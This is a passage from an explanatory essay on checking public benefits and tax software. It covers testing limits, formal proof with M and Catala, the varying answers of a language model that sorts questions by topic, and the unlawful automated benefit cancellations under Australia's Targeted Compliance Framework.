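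The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry. Several vendors said they used the form to attract customers, but they also worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate. Many agencies lack the expertise to do this, and some officials do not want the detail, including one who said she cared only about how the product solves the problem.

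These disclosures were voluntary, and many of the products do not decide anyone's case, so vendors might reveal more under a binding contract for a benefits system. Kuehnert and colleagues see the FactSheet as a way to open a conversation, which a buyer should follow with independent evaluation. Several of the checks above need little help from the vendor. To audit random cases or compare two programs, an agency needs its own case files and the software's results, but not the code. Traceability does require the vendor's help, so the agency should make the record a contract requirement before it pays.

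### The person already wronged

Auditing a sample of awards can show that 1% are wrong, but it does not correct the wrong awards outside the sample. The EDPS points out that auditors examine decisions after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. Mr D needed his visa back within days, and an annual audit would not have achieved that.

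Institutional checks can still lead to remedies for many more people than appeals can. When an audit traces an error to a rule, the office can search its records for everyone it applied that rule to, recalculate their awards and pay what it owes, including to people who never complained. But it also needs the legal power and the will to correct past awards. The regulations that followed the *Johnson* judgment, for example, did not correct awards for earlier months.

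Green would have agencies show that human review improves decisions before they rely on it. That test is sensible for an official who approves every output, but it fits a claimant's right to appeal less well, because an appeal also lets her put her case to someone who must answer it. If an experiment found that appeals barely improved a scheme's overall accuracy, the agency would have a reason to improve the appeals, but no good reason to abolish them.

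## How much testing and proof can establish before a system is used

Green wants agencies to show that their software is fit for use before anyone's case depends on it. They can test it by running it on chosen cases and checking the results, but this covers only those cases. They can also write down a property the code should have and prove mathematically that it holds in every case, though the proof doesn't cover any other property.

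### Too many combinations to try

A benefit rule that depends on 40 yes/no facts, such as whether the claimant has a partner or pays rent, has 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all would take roughly 35 years. Real programs often take far more inputs. The program that computes French income tax accepts 2,459 (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, 2020).

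Faster computers help testing less than one might expect, because the answers also have to be checked. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests of a control algorithm already in service. One processor core could run the algorithm about a million times a second, but only 320 times a second when it also checked each result against a formal specification. At those speeds, a 32-core machine could run 2⁴⁰ cases in under ten hours, but would need more than three years to check them as well.

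Testers can try every possible input to a small program. Three whole numbers from 0 to 255 and three yes/no flags, for example, have about 134 million combinations, and Ashmore estimated that a 32-core machine could check them all within a day.

With larger programs, testers can try every small case and hope that these reveal most of the faults. *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (Coppit, Yang and colleagues, 2005) describes such a test of Galileo, a program that NASA uses to estimate how likely complex equipment is to fail. Its input is a diagram of parts and of the ways in which one failure can cause another. The researchers generated diagrams systematically, starting with the smallest, and ran Galileo on more than 250,000 of them. The tests revealed faults in Galileo, in the formal specification and in the second program used to check the answers. A benefits office could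 similarly try every household with up to two adults and three children, using a few ages and incomes for each person, but it would miss a fault that affects only households with four or more children.

### Nine tests for forty facts

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Rick Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and his colleagues examined reported failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. They counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. If that pattern holds elsewhere, testers need to cover only the combinations of any few facts at a time, rather than every combination of all 40.

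Covering pairs takes surprisingly few tests. Forty facts form 780 pairs, and each pair can take four forms: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Nine tests can cover all 3,120 possibilities:

1. In the first test, every fact is "no", which covers no-no for every pair.
2. In the other eight tests, each fact is "yes" exactly five times, and no two facts are "yes" in the same five tests. There are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight, which is enough for 40 facts.
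3. Any two facts are both "yes" in at least two of the eight tests, because five and five add up to more than eight.
4. Since the two sets of five differ, each fact is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no".

These nine tests can miss a fault that appears only when three particular facts are all "yes". Covering every combination of six facts takes at least 64 tests and in practice many more, though far fewer than a trillion.

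The method also depends on which facts testers include and how they divide them. Incomes and dates can take many values, so testers have to divide them into ranges, and a fault may lie at a boundary they did not think of. Danielle Johnson's loss under Universal Credit needed about five conditions: a monthly salary, a payday on the last working day, an assessment period that began at the end of the month, a month that ended on a weekend or holiday, and a work allowance. That is within Kuhn's limit of six, but testers would have found the problem only if they had included paydays and calendar dates among the facts, and had then recognised a correctly calculated award as a bad result.

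Kuhn's evidence comes from failures that people noticed and reported. A benefit payment that is £40 too low is harder to notice than a browser crash because it looks like any other payment. Unreported failures may require more conditions to coincide than reported ones do.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Some software has to be so reliable that no practical amount of testing could confirm it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a steady rate, a system that just meets this standard fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they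 would wait 114 years. If the standard were ten times more lenient, at one failure in a billion hours, the average wait with one copy would still be about 114,000 years.

Developers who repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate still face a long wait, because each remaining fault is rarer than the one before and takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required failure rate, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

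Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, came to the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run without failure. On the usual mathematical version of having no opinion, if the system has run for *t* hours, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is:

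*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If the only evidence is 1,000 hours of operation without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. An engineer can be more confident only with other evidence, such as the care taken in development. Littlewood and Strigini argued that such evidence was far too weak to justify confidence in a billion more hours without failure.

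These results support Parnas's doubts about the missile shield. They are a weaker argument against benefits software, because no benefits office needs to show that its software fails at most once in a billion hours.

### Error rates that a benefits office can estimate

An office that pays benefits usually cares about the share of decisions that are wrong. If it tests *n* cases and finds no errors, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on that share at 95% confidence. The table shows how many cases the office must test without finding an error to meet three different targets, and how long staff would take to check the results by hand at five minutes per case.

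| Highest acceptable error rate | Tests needed, all correct | Time to check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250,000 hours |

An ordinary office could run enough tests to meet the first two targets, but the third needs an automatic check. Ashmore gives 4.61 million tests for one in a million because he uses 99% confidence.

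Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their aviation standard. Benefit software is similar for each household, since it calculates an award once a month in a fraction of a second. But they warned that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program.

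The estimate also holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of claimants have two jobs, and the software gets half of their awards wrong. Its true error rate is 1%. The office runs 3,000 tests, but the staff who write them think mostly of typical households and include only three claimants with two jobs. There is a one in eight chance that all three awards are correct, in which case the office would report an error rate below 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Tests that matched the population would have included 60 people with two jobs and almost certainly revealed the fault.

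The best source of realistic test cases is last year's files. A new benefit has none, and an existing benefit's files describe people who lived under last year's rules, so a change in the law can make a good test set misleading.

### When nobody has the right answer

A test oracle is an independent source of the right answer, which testers compare with the program's result. For an addition program, a pocket calculator is enough. For tax and benefits, the oracle is often an expert who works out the case by hand, which is expensive. For *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko interviewed lawyers and programmers in a large French administration. The lawyers wrote the test cases, and tight budgets limited their number and quality.

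An independently written second program can serve as an oracle. Coppit and colleagues checked Galileo against Nova, a slower but simpler program they had built directly from the formal specification. When the two disagreed, experts calculated the answer by hand, which was manageable because the cases were small. An office can do the same with a plain spreadsheet version of its benefit rules. The spreadsheet will not reveal mistakes that its writers and the programmers both made, such as misreading a regulation in the same way.

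### Comparing taxpayers with each other

Testers can sometimes check a program without knowing the right answer by checking how two of its answers relate. A user may not know how many pages a search engine should find for "housing benefit", but adding the word "Leeds" should not return more pages. This technique, called metamorphic testing, changes a case in a known way and checks whether the result changes as it should.

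Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied metamorphic testing to OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program for American tax returns. Working with legal and tax experts, they turned official tax guidance into 16 relations between taxpayers. One relation requires that a blind person get at least as good a result as an otherwise identical person who is not blind. Another covers married people who file separate returns. In 2020 they could not receive the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-income workers, so claiming it should not have changed their result.

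The tool generates a random taxpayer, makes the altered copy and runs the program on both. If the results break the relation by more than a dollar, it records a failure and searches similar cases for worse ones. The team ran each 15-minute search ten times. The table gives the average number of pairs for three of the relations.

| What should make no difference | 2018 and 2019 versions | 2020 version | 2021 version |
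|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming the earned income credit when married and filing separately | No failures | 16,381 of 19,936 pairs failed | No failures |
| Claiming the credit as a couple with an income above the limit | No failures | All 18,258 failed | All 16,556 failed |
| Listing medical costs too small to deduct | No failures | 15 of 36,160 failed | 5,508 of 27,348 failed |

The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every relation the team could test. The 2020 version failed seven of the 16, and the 2021 version failed six. The failures for married people filing separately disappeared because the law changed to allow them the credit in 2021, not because anyone had repaired the program.

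The tool then searched the failures for patterns. For medical costs, the program failed when the costs exceeded $13,487 and the user itemized deductions instead of taking the standard deduction. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suspect that an update that introduced this choice did not cover every case.

The tool generates taxpayers without regard to how common they are, so its failure counts are not error rates. In the two credit relations, the program accepted a claim without checking whether the person was eligible. This would not have harmed users who correctly left that line blank, but those who filled it in by mistake got no warning, and American courts do not accept misuse of tax software as a defence against penalties.

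Metamorphic testing misses any error that affects both people being compared equally. A program that overcharged everyone by $100 could pass all 16 relations. The experts also have to choose the relations well. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues justify the method with the legal principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment, but tax law contains many thresholds at which one extra dollar changes the result. Someone who knows the law has to write those thresholds into the relations and update them every year.

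The method suits the Universal Credit problem. A tester could have required that two people with the same job, hours, pay and household receive the same total over a year, whatever day their employers paid them. The tester would not have needed to know the right award for either person. Johnson's awards for 2018 came to about £484 less than those of someone paid mid-month. But the department defended its rule in court for years, so it might have replied that the law contains no such requirement. When a comparison fails, policy staff have to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

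### What Rice's theorem rules out

Kroll acknowledged that there are mathematical limits to what anyone can learn by analysing programs. The best known is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns questions about what programs do, such as "Does this program ever produce a negative award?" Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no single method can answer such a question correctly for every program. The argument goes like this:

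1. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could tell, for any program, whether it ever produces a negative award.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that runs P, ignores its results and, if P finishes, produces a negative award.
3. The new program produces a negative award only if P finishes. By applying the checker to it, we would learn whether P finishes or runs for ever.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this for every program. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

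The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove properties of a particular program. For example, the Universal Credit program deducts either nothing or a fixed share of the earnings above the work allowance. Neither deduction can be negative, which proves that the program never pays any claimant more than the maximum amount.

Programmers can also avoid the difficulty by using a language in which every program finishes. M, which the French tax authority uses to write its income tax rules, has no loops that could run for ever and no functions that call themselves. The same is true of Catala, a newer language for legal rules. Nobody can write program P in such a language. However, the language may be too limited. In the 1990s the French authority needed calculations that ran across several tax years, which M could not express. It added them in C,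 a general-purpose language, and that part grew to 35,000 lines.

### Income tax in France

Proving anything about a system can first require a lot of work, as it did with French income tax. The tax authority had written its rules in about 92,000 lines of M, a language it designed in 1990. Outsiders had no precise account of what M programs meant, and the authority had not published the C code. Merigoux and colleagues spent more than a year working out how the language behaved. They first typed invented cases into the public tax calculator and studied the results. Later the authority let them read the code in its offices, as long as they took nothing away.

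M, the language the tax rules are written in, has some odd conventions. It treats an empty box on the tax form differently from a zero. An empty box plus five gives five, but an empty box times five gives an empty box. Dividing by zero gives zero. A programmer who moved the rules into a modern language without knowing these conventions could change how much tax people owe.

After writing down these conventions, they proved that every properly formed M program ends in a value or an error message, so their account of the language leaves no case undefined. They checked the proof with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They then built Mlang, a new translator that turns the rules into code a computer can run. That code gave the expected result on every case in the authority's private test collection. When they varied the arithmetic, greater precision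 did not change the test results, but every rounding method other than the standard one produced wrong answers.

In 2020 the authority approved a move to Mlang. But the proof concerned the language, and the evidence about the tax itself came from tests. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), an outside account, describes the project's ultimate aim as a proof that the code carries out the tax laws correctly.

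### Family benefits and a missed exception

Catala is a programming language for translating statutes into code. A statute usually gives a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages away. American tax law, for instance, exempts up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a home, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In most programming languages, a programmer has to gather the rule and its exceptions into one block of code, which is hard for a lawyer to compare with the law. In Catala, the programmer writes each exception next to the paragraph it comes from, so readers can trace the code to the law, and the language combines the exceptions with the general rule.

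Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to write out the rules for French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. Their version came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. They compared its results with the official online calculator and found no differences in their test cases. The calculator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code to check that case and noticed a different error. Families in France's overseas territories who have one child are exempt from the income cap on the benefit, but the calculator applied the cap to them. The team reported the error, and it was soon gone from the code.

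People found this error by comparing two versions of the law line by line, not through a proof, and their own tests had missed it. The error was also in a public calculator, and Merigoux and colleagues do not report that anyone lost money because of it.

The designers' proof covers a different part of the project, the core of the translation from Catala into ordinary code. It took 3,500 lines to cover a translation of about 100 lines. While writing it, the designers discovered that the theorem they first set out to prove was false, and they had to prove another. This supports both sides of the argument about predictability, because careful designers found their mistake before release but had made it in a very small and well-understood piece of code.

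### From a trillion combinations to 186,390 tests

Catala's structure also reduces the number of tests needed. Many combinations of facts lead a program through the same steps, so one test can stand for all of them. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that looks for one case for each path through the rules. Its example is an invented income tax with a normal rate of 20%, a rate of 10% for households with an income of $10,000 or less, and a rate of 15% for households with three or more children.

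The tool starts with an arbitrary household, say one with an income of $50,000 and no children. It runs the program and records which conditions held, in this case that the income was above $10,000 and there were fewer than three children. It then reverses one condition and uses another program, called a solver, to find a household that fits. The solver might return one with an income of $8,000 and no children. The tool repeats this until no new paths remain or the time runs out. Along the way it reaches a household with an income of $8,000 and three children. Both exceptions apply to this family, and the law does not specify which takes precedence, so the program stops with an error. The error reveals the gap in the law even though the tool was not given the right answer.

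The tool took less than seven hours of computing time to produce 186,390 tests for the French housing benefits code, which is 19,655 lines of Catala including the legal text. It detects crashes, missing rules and conflicts between exceptions. It can't detect whether a lawyer has misread an article, so somebody still has to compare the results with the law. At five minutes a case, that would take one lawyer nearly ten years. Goutagny and colleagues therefore also worked on making the cases easier for people to read.

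Dates cause a similar problem. If a monthly period starts on 31 January, the law may not state whether the next one starts on 28 February or 1 March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to Catala that tries to prove whether the choice can affect a program's result. The office may ignore the ambiguity if the result can't change, but otherwise a lawyer has to decide.

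### A proof is only as good as its specification

Even a complete proof shows only that a program matches its specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do. The specification may misstate the law, and the law may produce results that nobody wanted. A proof that the Universal Credit program followed the regulations would not have changed Johnson's awards. If the specification had also included the invariant that an award remains stable while circumstances stay the same, the proof would have failed and shown where the two requirements conflict.

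Readable specifications make such errors easier to find. Parnas had objected that formal descriptions of software were often harder to read than the software, and Catala is partly an answer to him. Merigoux and colleagues tested its readability on 18 law students who had never programmed. The students received a short introduction to an American tax provision, read the code for it and had 15 minutes to ask questions. Seven then said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. The team had planted an error by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least", and only two of the seven spotted it.

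The team found this encouraging after so little training, and the students were French lawyers reading American law. But five of the seven were still ready to certify code that did the opposite of what the provision required. A public body that relies on lawyers to approve formal rules should plant errors in the drafts to measure how many the lawyers catch.

### Language models that change their answers

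The methods that work for written rules transfer poorly to language models. Proof is of little help because a claimant's letter has no fixed list of facts to combine, and no statute specifies the correct reading of every sentence. Testers can still estimate an error rate from realistic letters with known answers, but testing each letter only once may mislead them, since the model may answer differently next time. If a model misreads a letter once in 20 attempts on average, it has about a 77% chance of reading that letter correctly five times in a row.

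In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured how much this matters in a public-service task. Yorke used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, and their labels served as the oracle. Yorke tried eight configurations that a public body could reasonably choose. One gave the model full descriptions of the topics and six worked examples, one left out the examples, and another had the model reason before it answered.

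To test the model's stability, Yorke ran the first of these configurations five times with the same instructions, questions and settings. The settings made the model pick the most likely fragment of text at each step instead of choosing at random. Any two runs still disagreed on 2.78% of the questions on average, and the topic assigned to 65 questions (5.42%) changed at least once. If an office sorted 100,000 letters a month with the same consistency, about 2,800 would change category on a second run.

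Changing the configuration had a larger effect, although it barely showed in the overall accuracy. The least accurate configuration matched the human coders on 68.2% of questions and the most accurate on 70.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the configurations disagreed on the topic of 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions that all eight labelled. An agency that compared only the accuracy figures might conclude that the choice of configuration did not matter, even though it could decide which office dealt with some people's letters.

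Agreement between the configurations did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same topic and the human coders gave another. Sometimes the coders may have been wrong, or the question may have had two reasonable topics. In 2006, for example, a member of parliament asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The coders filed the question under law and crime, and three of the configurations chose social welfare. But all eight configurations use the same model and can share its mistakes, so an office cannot use one configuration's answers to establish whether another's are correct.

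An evaluator can also raise the reported accuracy without improving the model. When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all the configurations agreed, the first configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A vendor could raise its reported accuracy in the same way by leaving out "unclear" cases, so a buyer should ask which cases were excluded.

Many offices plan to send uncertain answers to a person. Yorke simulated a rule that referred any answer scoring below 0.99, with the score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the possible topics. Depending on the configuration, the rule would have referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers. The lowest figure came from the configuration that asked the model to reason first. Its score may have been taken from the reasoning instead of the final answer, so the figure is not evidence that reasoning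 makes models overconfident. An office therefore has to test the rule that selects cases for review as well as the model.

The study covers one task and one older model, and newer models may be more consistent. The repeated runs were done about five months after the main experiment, and the company may have changed the model in between, so Yorke can't fully separate the effects of the configuration from those of time. A public body that rents a model faces the same uncertainty, because its test results apply to one version with one set of instructions, and it needs the vendor's help to know when either has changed.

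Official guidance already recommends some of these checks. Yorke examined 37 British and European documents and found that the British audit offices advise running the same instructions several times. Another British framework gives an example in which a system passes if reviewers accept more than 80% of sampled answers. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but the provisions Yorke cites set no common measure of consistency. Agencies and vendors mostly choose their own measures and pass marks.

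### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Parnas and Kroll differ on whether the number of serious surprises would level off or keep falling if public bodies applied all these methods thoroughly. The French projects measured how well code agreed with existing tests and how many paths the new tests covered, but deciding between the two views requires counting the surprises that reach claimants.

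A randomized trial could measure how much thorough checking before launch reduces serious surprises. From 40 cities about to replace their welfare software, researchers would choose 20 at random and pay for the full set of checks: rules written next to the law, a test for every path, comparisons between related claimants and a realistic sample of old cases. The other 20 would follow their usual practice. Each city would record in advance the error rate it expects. For three years, auditors who do not know which cities had the extra checks would count the serious surprises, including results that follow the rules but defeat the purpose of the benefit. The trial would have to compare whole systems, because Parnas expects problems to come from combinations of parts.

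If none of the 20 carefully checked systems produced a serious surprise, Kroll's view would gain a good deal of support, although the true share of such systems with a surprise could still be as high as about 14%. If eight of them did, compared with 12 of the others, Parnas's view would look stronger. The researchers would have to decide on the list of checks before they started. Otherwise, after every surprise, Kroll's supporters could name one more check that a responsible builder would have made.

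A cheaper version could use faults already on record. Researchers would give testers the pre-release design documents of old benefit systems, some with a known fault and some without, and count the faults the testers found in a fixed time. The testers must not have heard of the cases, which rules out Universal Credit.

To test forecasts of a language model's errors, an office would estimate the error rate from a sample of letters, publish the estimate and compare it with the audited rate over the following months. It would repeat this each time the vendor changed the model. If the estimates stayed close to the audited rates through several changes, the office could predict the model's error rate even though nobody could explain the individual answers.

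## What happens when the law, the data or the population changes

A test shows how one version of the software behaves under the law in force at the time, with the claimants and data in the sample. If any of these changes, the test result may no longer hold.

A change in the population can change the software's overall error rate, even if the error rate within each group stays the same. In the earlier example, the software got half the awards wrong for people with two jobs, who made up 2% of claimants, so its overall error rate was 1%. If a weak economy raises their share to 10%, the overall rate rises to 5%, although neither the code nor the law has changed.

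A change in the law alters which results count as errors. The software still calculates the same award for the same facts, but that award is no longer lawful. Programmers often check an updated system with regression tests, which rerun old cases to confirm that the results have stayed the same. A program that nobody has updated since parliament amended the law will pass all of these tests.

Changes to a data feed can alter what the inputs mean. Suppose a tax office used to send each claimant's pay after tax and now sends pay before tax. The figures still look like wages, so the program accepts them, and the awards come out too low.

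A programmer who corrects an error for one group may create a new error for another, so old test results remain valid only for the parts of the software that the correction did not affect. When a program's parts depend on each other in complicated ways, nobody may know which parts those are. An office that rents a language model may not know that the vendor has changed it.

Lawyers follow amendments to the law and programmers know the code, but few people know both. An Australian system that penalises unemployed people went wrong several times between 2018 and 2024, once because nobody had checked the software against an amended law.

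### How Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework works

Australians on unemployment payments must do certain tasks in return, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 1 July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people who miss these tasks without a good reason. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy and runs the software. Contracted employment services providers report missed tasks, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the heaviest penalties.

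1. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit, which lasts six months, and moves to the Warning Zone.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks suit them. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone who turns out to be unable to manage the tasks goes back to the Green Zone.
3. The others enter the Penalty Zone. There, the first missed task without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, waits four weeks and has to apply again.
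4. Three months without a missed task take the person back to the Green Zone.

About 640,000 people were subject to these obligations in late 2024. Most recipients of the main unemployment payment get between $715 and $837 a fortnight, below the estimated poverty line of $978 for a single adult, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

### Old defects and a faulty repair

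The first two defects affected 1,165 people, keeping them in the Penalty Zone for too long. Suppose a woman should have returned to the Green Zone on 1 March but the software kept her in the Penalty Zone. If she missed an appointment on 10 March, she could lose a week's payment when she should have received one demerit.

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), from a review that DEWR commissioned, describes both defects as undetected from July 2018 until July 2023. The Ombudsman's timeline contradicts this. DEWR's IT staff identified the first defect, which dated from the launch, in April 2020. They identified the second, which followed policy changes in December 2020, in June 2021. In July 2023, staff who check the program's results discovered that the defects had led to wrongful penalties. DEWR repaired both defects that August and September.

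The repair created a third defect. When a provider or official removed a demerit, the software sometimes failed to let the person out of the Penalty Zone. The software wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people before DEWR noticed the fault in February 2024 and corrected it in April.

In May 2024, DEWR found a fourth defect, which had existed since the launch. The software had moved 88 people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia finished assessing whether they could manage their tasks. Deloitte treats the first two defects as one incident, so it counts three incidents and 1,326 people.

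### One word in the law

Before 8 April 2022, an official who found that someone had persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse had to impose the penalty. An amendment that took effect that day changed the word "must" in the law to "may". An official who found no reasonable excuse then also had to decide whether cancelling the payment was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

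Nobody changed the software. An official at Services Australia reviewed each case and recorded whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded a failure without an excuse, the software cancelled the payment at once, with no step for considering the new question. The Ombudsman found that officials did not consider it either.

An official therefore took part in each of these cancellations and could easily have predicted what the software would do. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the official answered one real question, but the law now required two. An official who thought the penalty too harsh could apparently avoid imposing it only by accepting an excuse she did not believe.

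Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the two agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people.

DEWR had drafted the amendment itself. Its policy team believed the new wording only brought the law into line with existing practice, since staff already restored a payment if the person gave a good excuse soon after losing it. The team also assumed DEWR's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the team understood what the amendment meant. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were therefore "never designed to support automation of decisions".

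Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021, a year before the amendment took effect, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". The agencies met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood the bill would not affect Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that conclusion. The government introduced the bill a month later.

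The policy team's prediction about the software was correct, because it went on working exactly as before. Their mistake was about the law.

### Why quality checks missed the cancellations

DEWR reviewed demerits, trained providers and tested the software before each release. The tests compared the software with DEWR's business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from. Nobody had updated those rules for the new discretion, and the code also left it out, so the tests would not detect the omission.

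Services Australia had a quality system that checked whether decisions had a basis in legislation and policy. In principle it should have caught the cancellations, but its staff assumed the automatic step was lawful. A separate team investigated cases in which a customer had come to serious harm, but it looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the usual procedure showed none. The agreement between the two agencies required Services Australia to provide case studies only when DEWR asked for them.

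More of the same checking would not have helped. An auditor could have examined all 985 cancellations and confirmed each one, just as an auditor could have confirmed Danielle Johnson's Universal Credit awards. But Johnson's awards followed the regulations, whereas these decisions broke the law. Anyone who started from the current text of the act could have found the fault in a single file. In its guide to automated decisions, the Ombudsman already advised agencies to begin testing with the legislation and to repeat the tests whenever they modify the system. The advice on repeating tests would not have prompted one here, however, because DEWR had not modified the system.

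### Ten months before the pause

External lawyers advising DEWR on a different matter raised the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice about it. It received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement at the time and told the Ombudsman's office in late November.

If the 985 cancellations came at an even rate, about 36 a month, roughly 350 happened after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but concluded that it should have acted without delay after March. By continuing, DEWR shifted the risk of being wrong from itself to the job seekers.

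The software also mistimed another kind of cancellation. Someone whose payment is on hold has 28 days to get back in touch with their provider. In September 2024, DEWR found that the software counted the 28 days from the notice that the person had missed a task, instead of the later notice that they had to reconnect, which gave them two days too few. DEWR ordered a pause on these cancellations on 24 September, but another 45 people lost their payments after that.

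Deloitte reports that DEWR attributed this to errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks. An order to stop is itself a policy change, which someone has to put into the software and test like any other. Deloitte's first urgent recommendation was to prevent the system from sending cancellations to Services Australia's computers during a pause, which would block them even if another part of the program still produced them.

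### Code that worked as designed

Deloitte traced much of the trouble to the way DEWR had changed the software since 2018. The original design kept the rules in a rules engine, which lets programmers change a rule without rewriting the rest of the program. But the programmers were short of time and had no dedicated maintenance budget, so they often wrote fixes directly into the code instead. These fixes added thousands of lines, some of which duplicated or contradicted others.

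DEWR also had no traceability record for the software, so a programmer who wanted to change a rule had to search several databases and workflows by hand. With such a record, an official in 2022 could have looked up the amended section and found the automatic cancellation listed beside it.

Deloitte objected to DEWR's use of the term "IT defect" for all three incidents because it fitted only the faulty repair. In the other two, the code did what its designers had intended in 2018, but they had translated the policy badly. This made Deloitte more confident that the software was technically stable and less confident in its decisions. Leveson found the same pattern in aerospace accidents, where the code correctly implemented the wrong requirements. Deloitte dates both incidents to the original design, but the Ombudsman says one of the underlying defects began after the policy changes of December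 2020.

The faulty repair fits the other explanation of software surprises better. Deloitte blamed it partly on the state of the code and partly on how DEWR had applied its regression testing procedures. Deloitte expected further changes to the code to cause more errors, and advised DEWR to make only essential changes, have legal, policy and technical staff examine each one, and keep a copy of the last working version. This leaves DEWR in the position that Weizenbaum described in 1972. Changing the code may harm people in ways DEWR cannot foresee, but if it leaves the code alone, the next amendment to the law may make the software unlawful again.

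Deloitte's evidence has weaknesses. Its reviewers had only a restricted view of the older code and could not check live data. Their longer final report cited works that do not exist, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model in preparing it. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR in October 2025 because staff had not followed its review procedures. A further corrected version replaced the report on 3 February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The Statement of Assurance also had faulty references, which Deloitte corrected in September 2025 without changing the findings. It still divides a quarter's suspensions by four, rather than three, to get a monthly average. But the Ombudsman also reached Deloitte's main finding, that the software did not follow the law, and DEWR accepted that it had not properly translated the legislation into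 its decisions and IT system.

Deloitte's estimate of the error rate is harder to defend. Deloitte divided the 1,326 affected people by about 640,000 cases a month over five years and got a rate below 0.01%. It compared this with error rates of 5% to 6.5% for manual data processing and concluded that the errors did not justify suspending the whole framework. But in most of those monthly cases nobody faced a financial penalty, so most of the defects could not do damage. The calculation also counts only known errors and omits the 964 people whose payments the agencies cancelled unlawfully. The error rate for those cancellations was 100%, because the software never allowed for the discretion.

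### Compensation and the restart

DEWR reviewed the 985 cancellations and decided whom to compensate. By 1 December 2025, the agencies had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman nevertheless found the process neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted to claim more had to find old records to prove their losses, even though the agencies had made the mistake.

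First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. These figures suggest that the lack of discretion mattered, because an official would have had most reason to consider these people's circumstances. They do not show that the software treated groups differently, since it applied the same rule to everyone.

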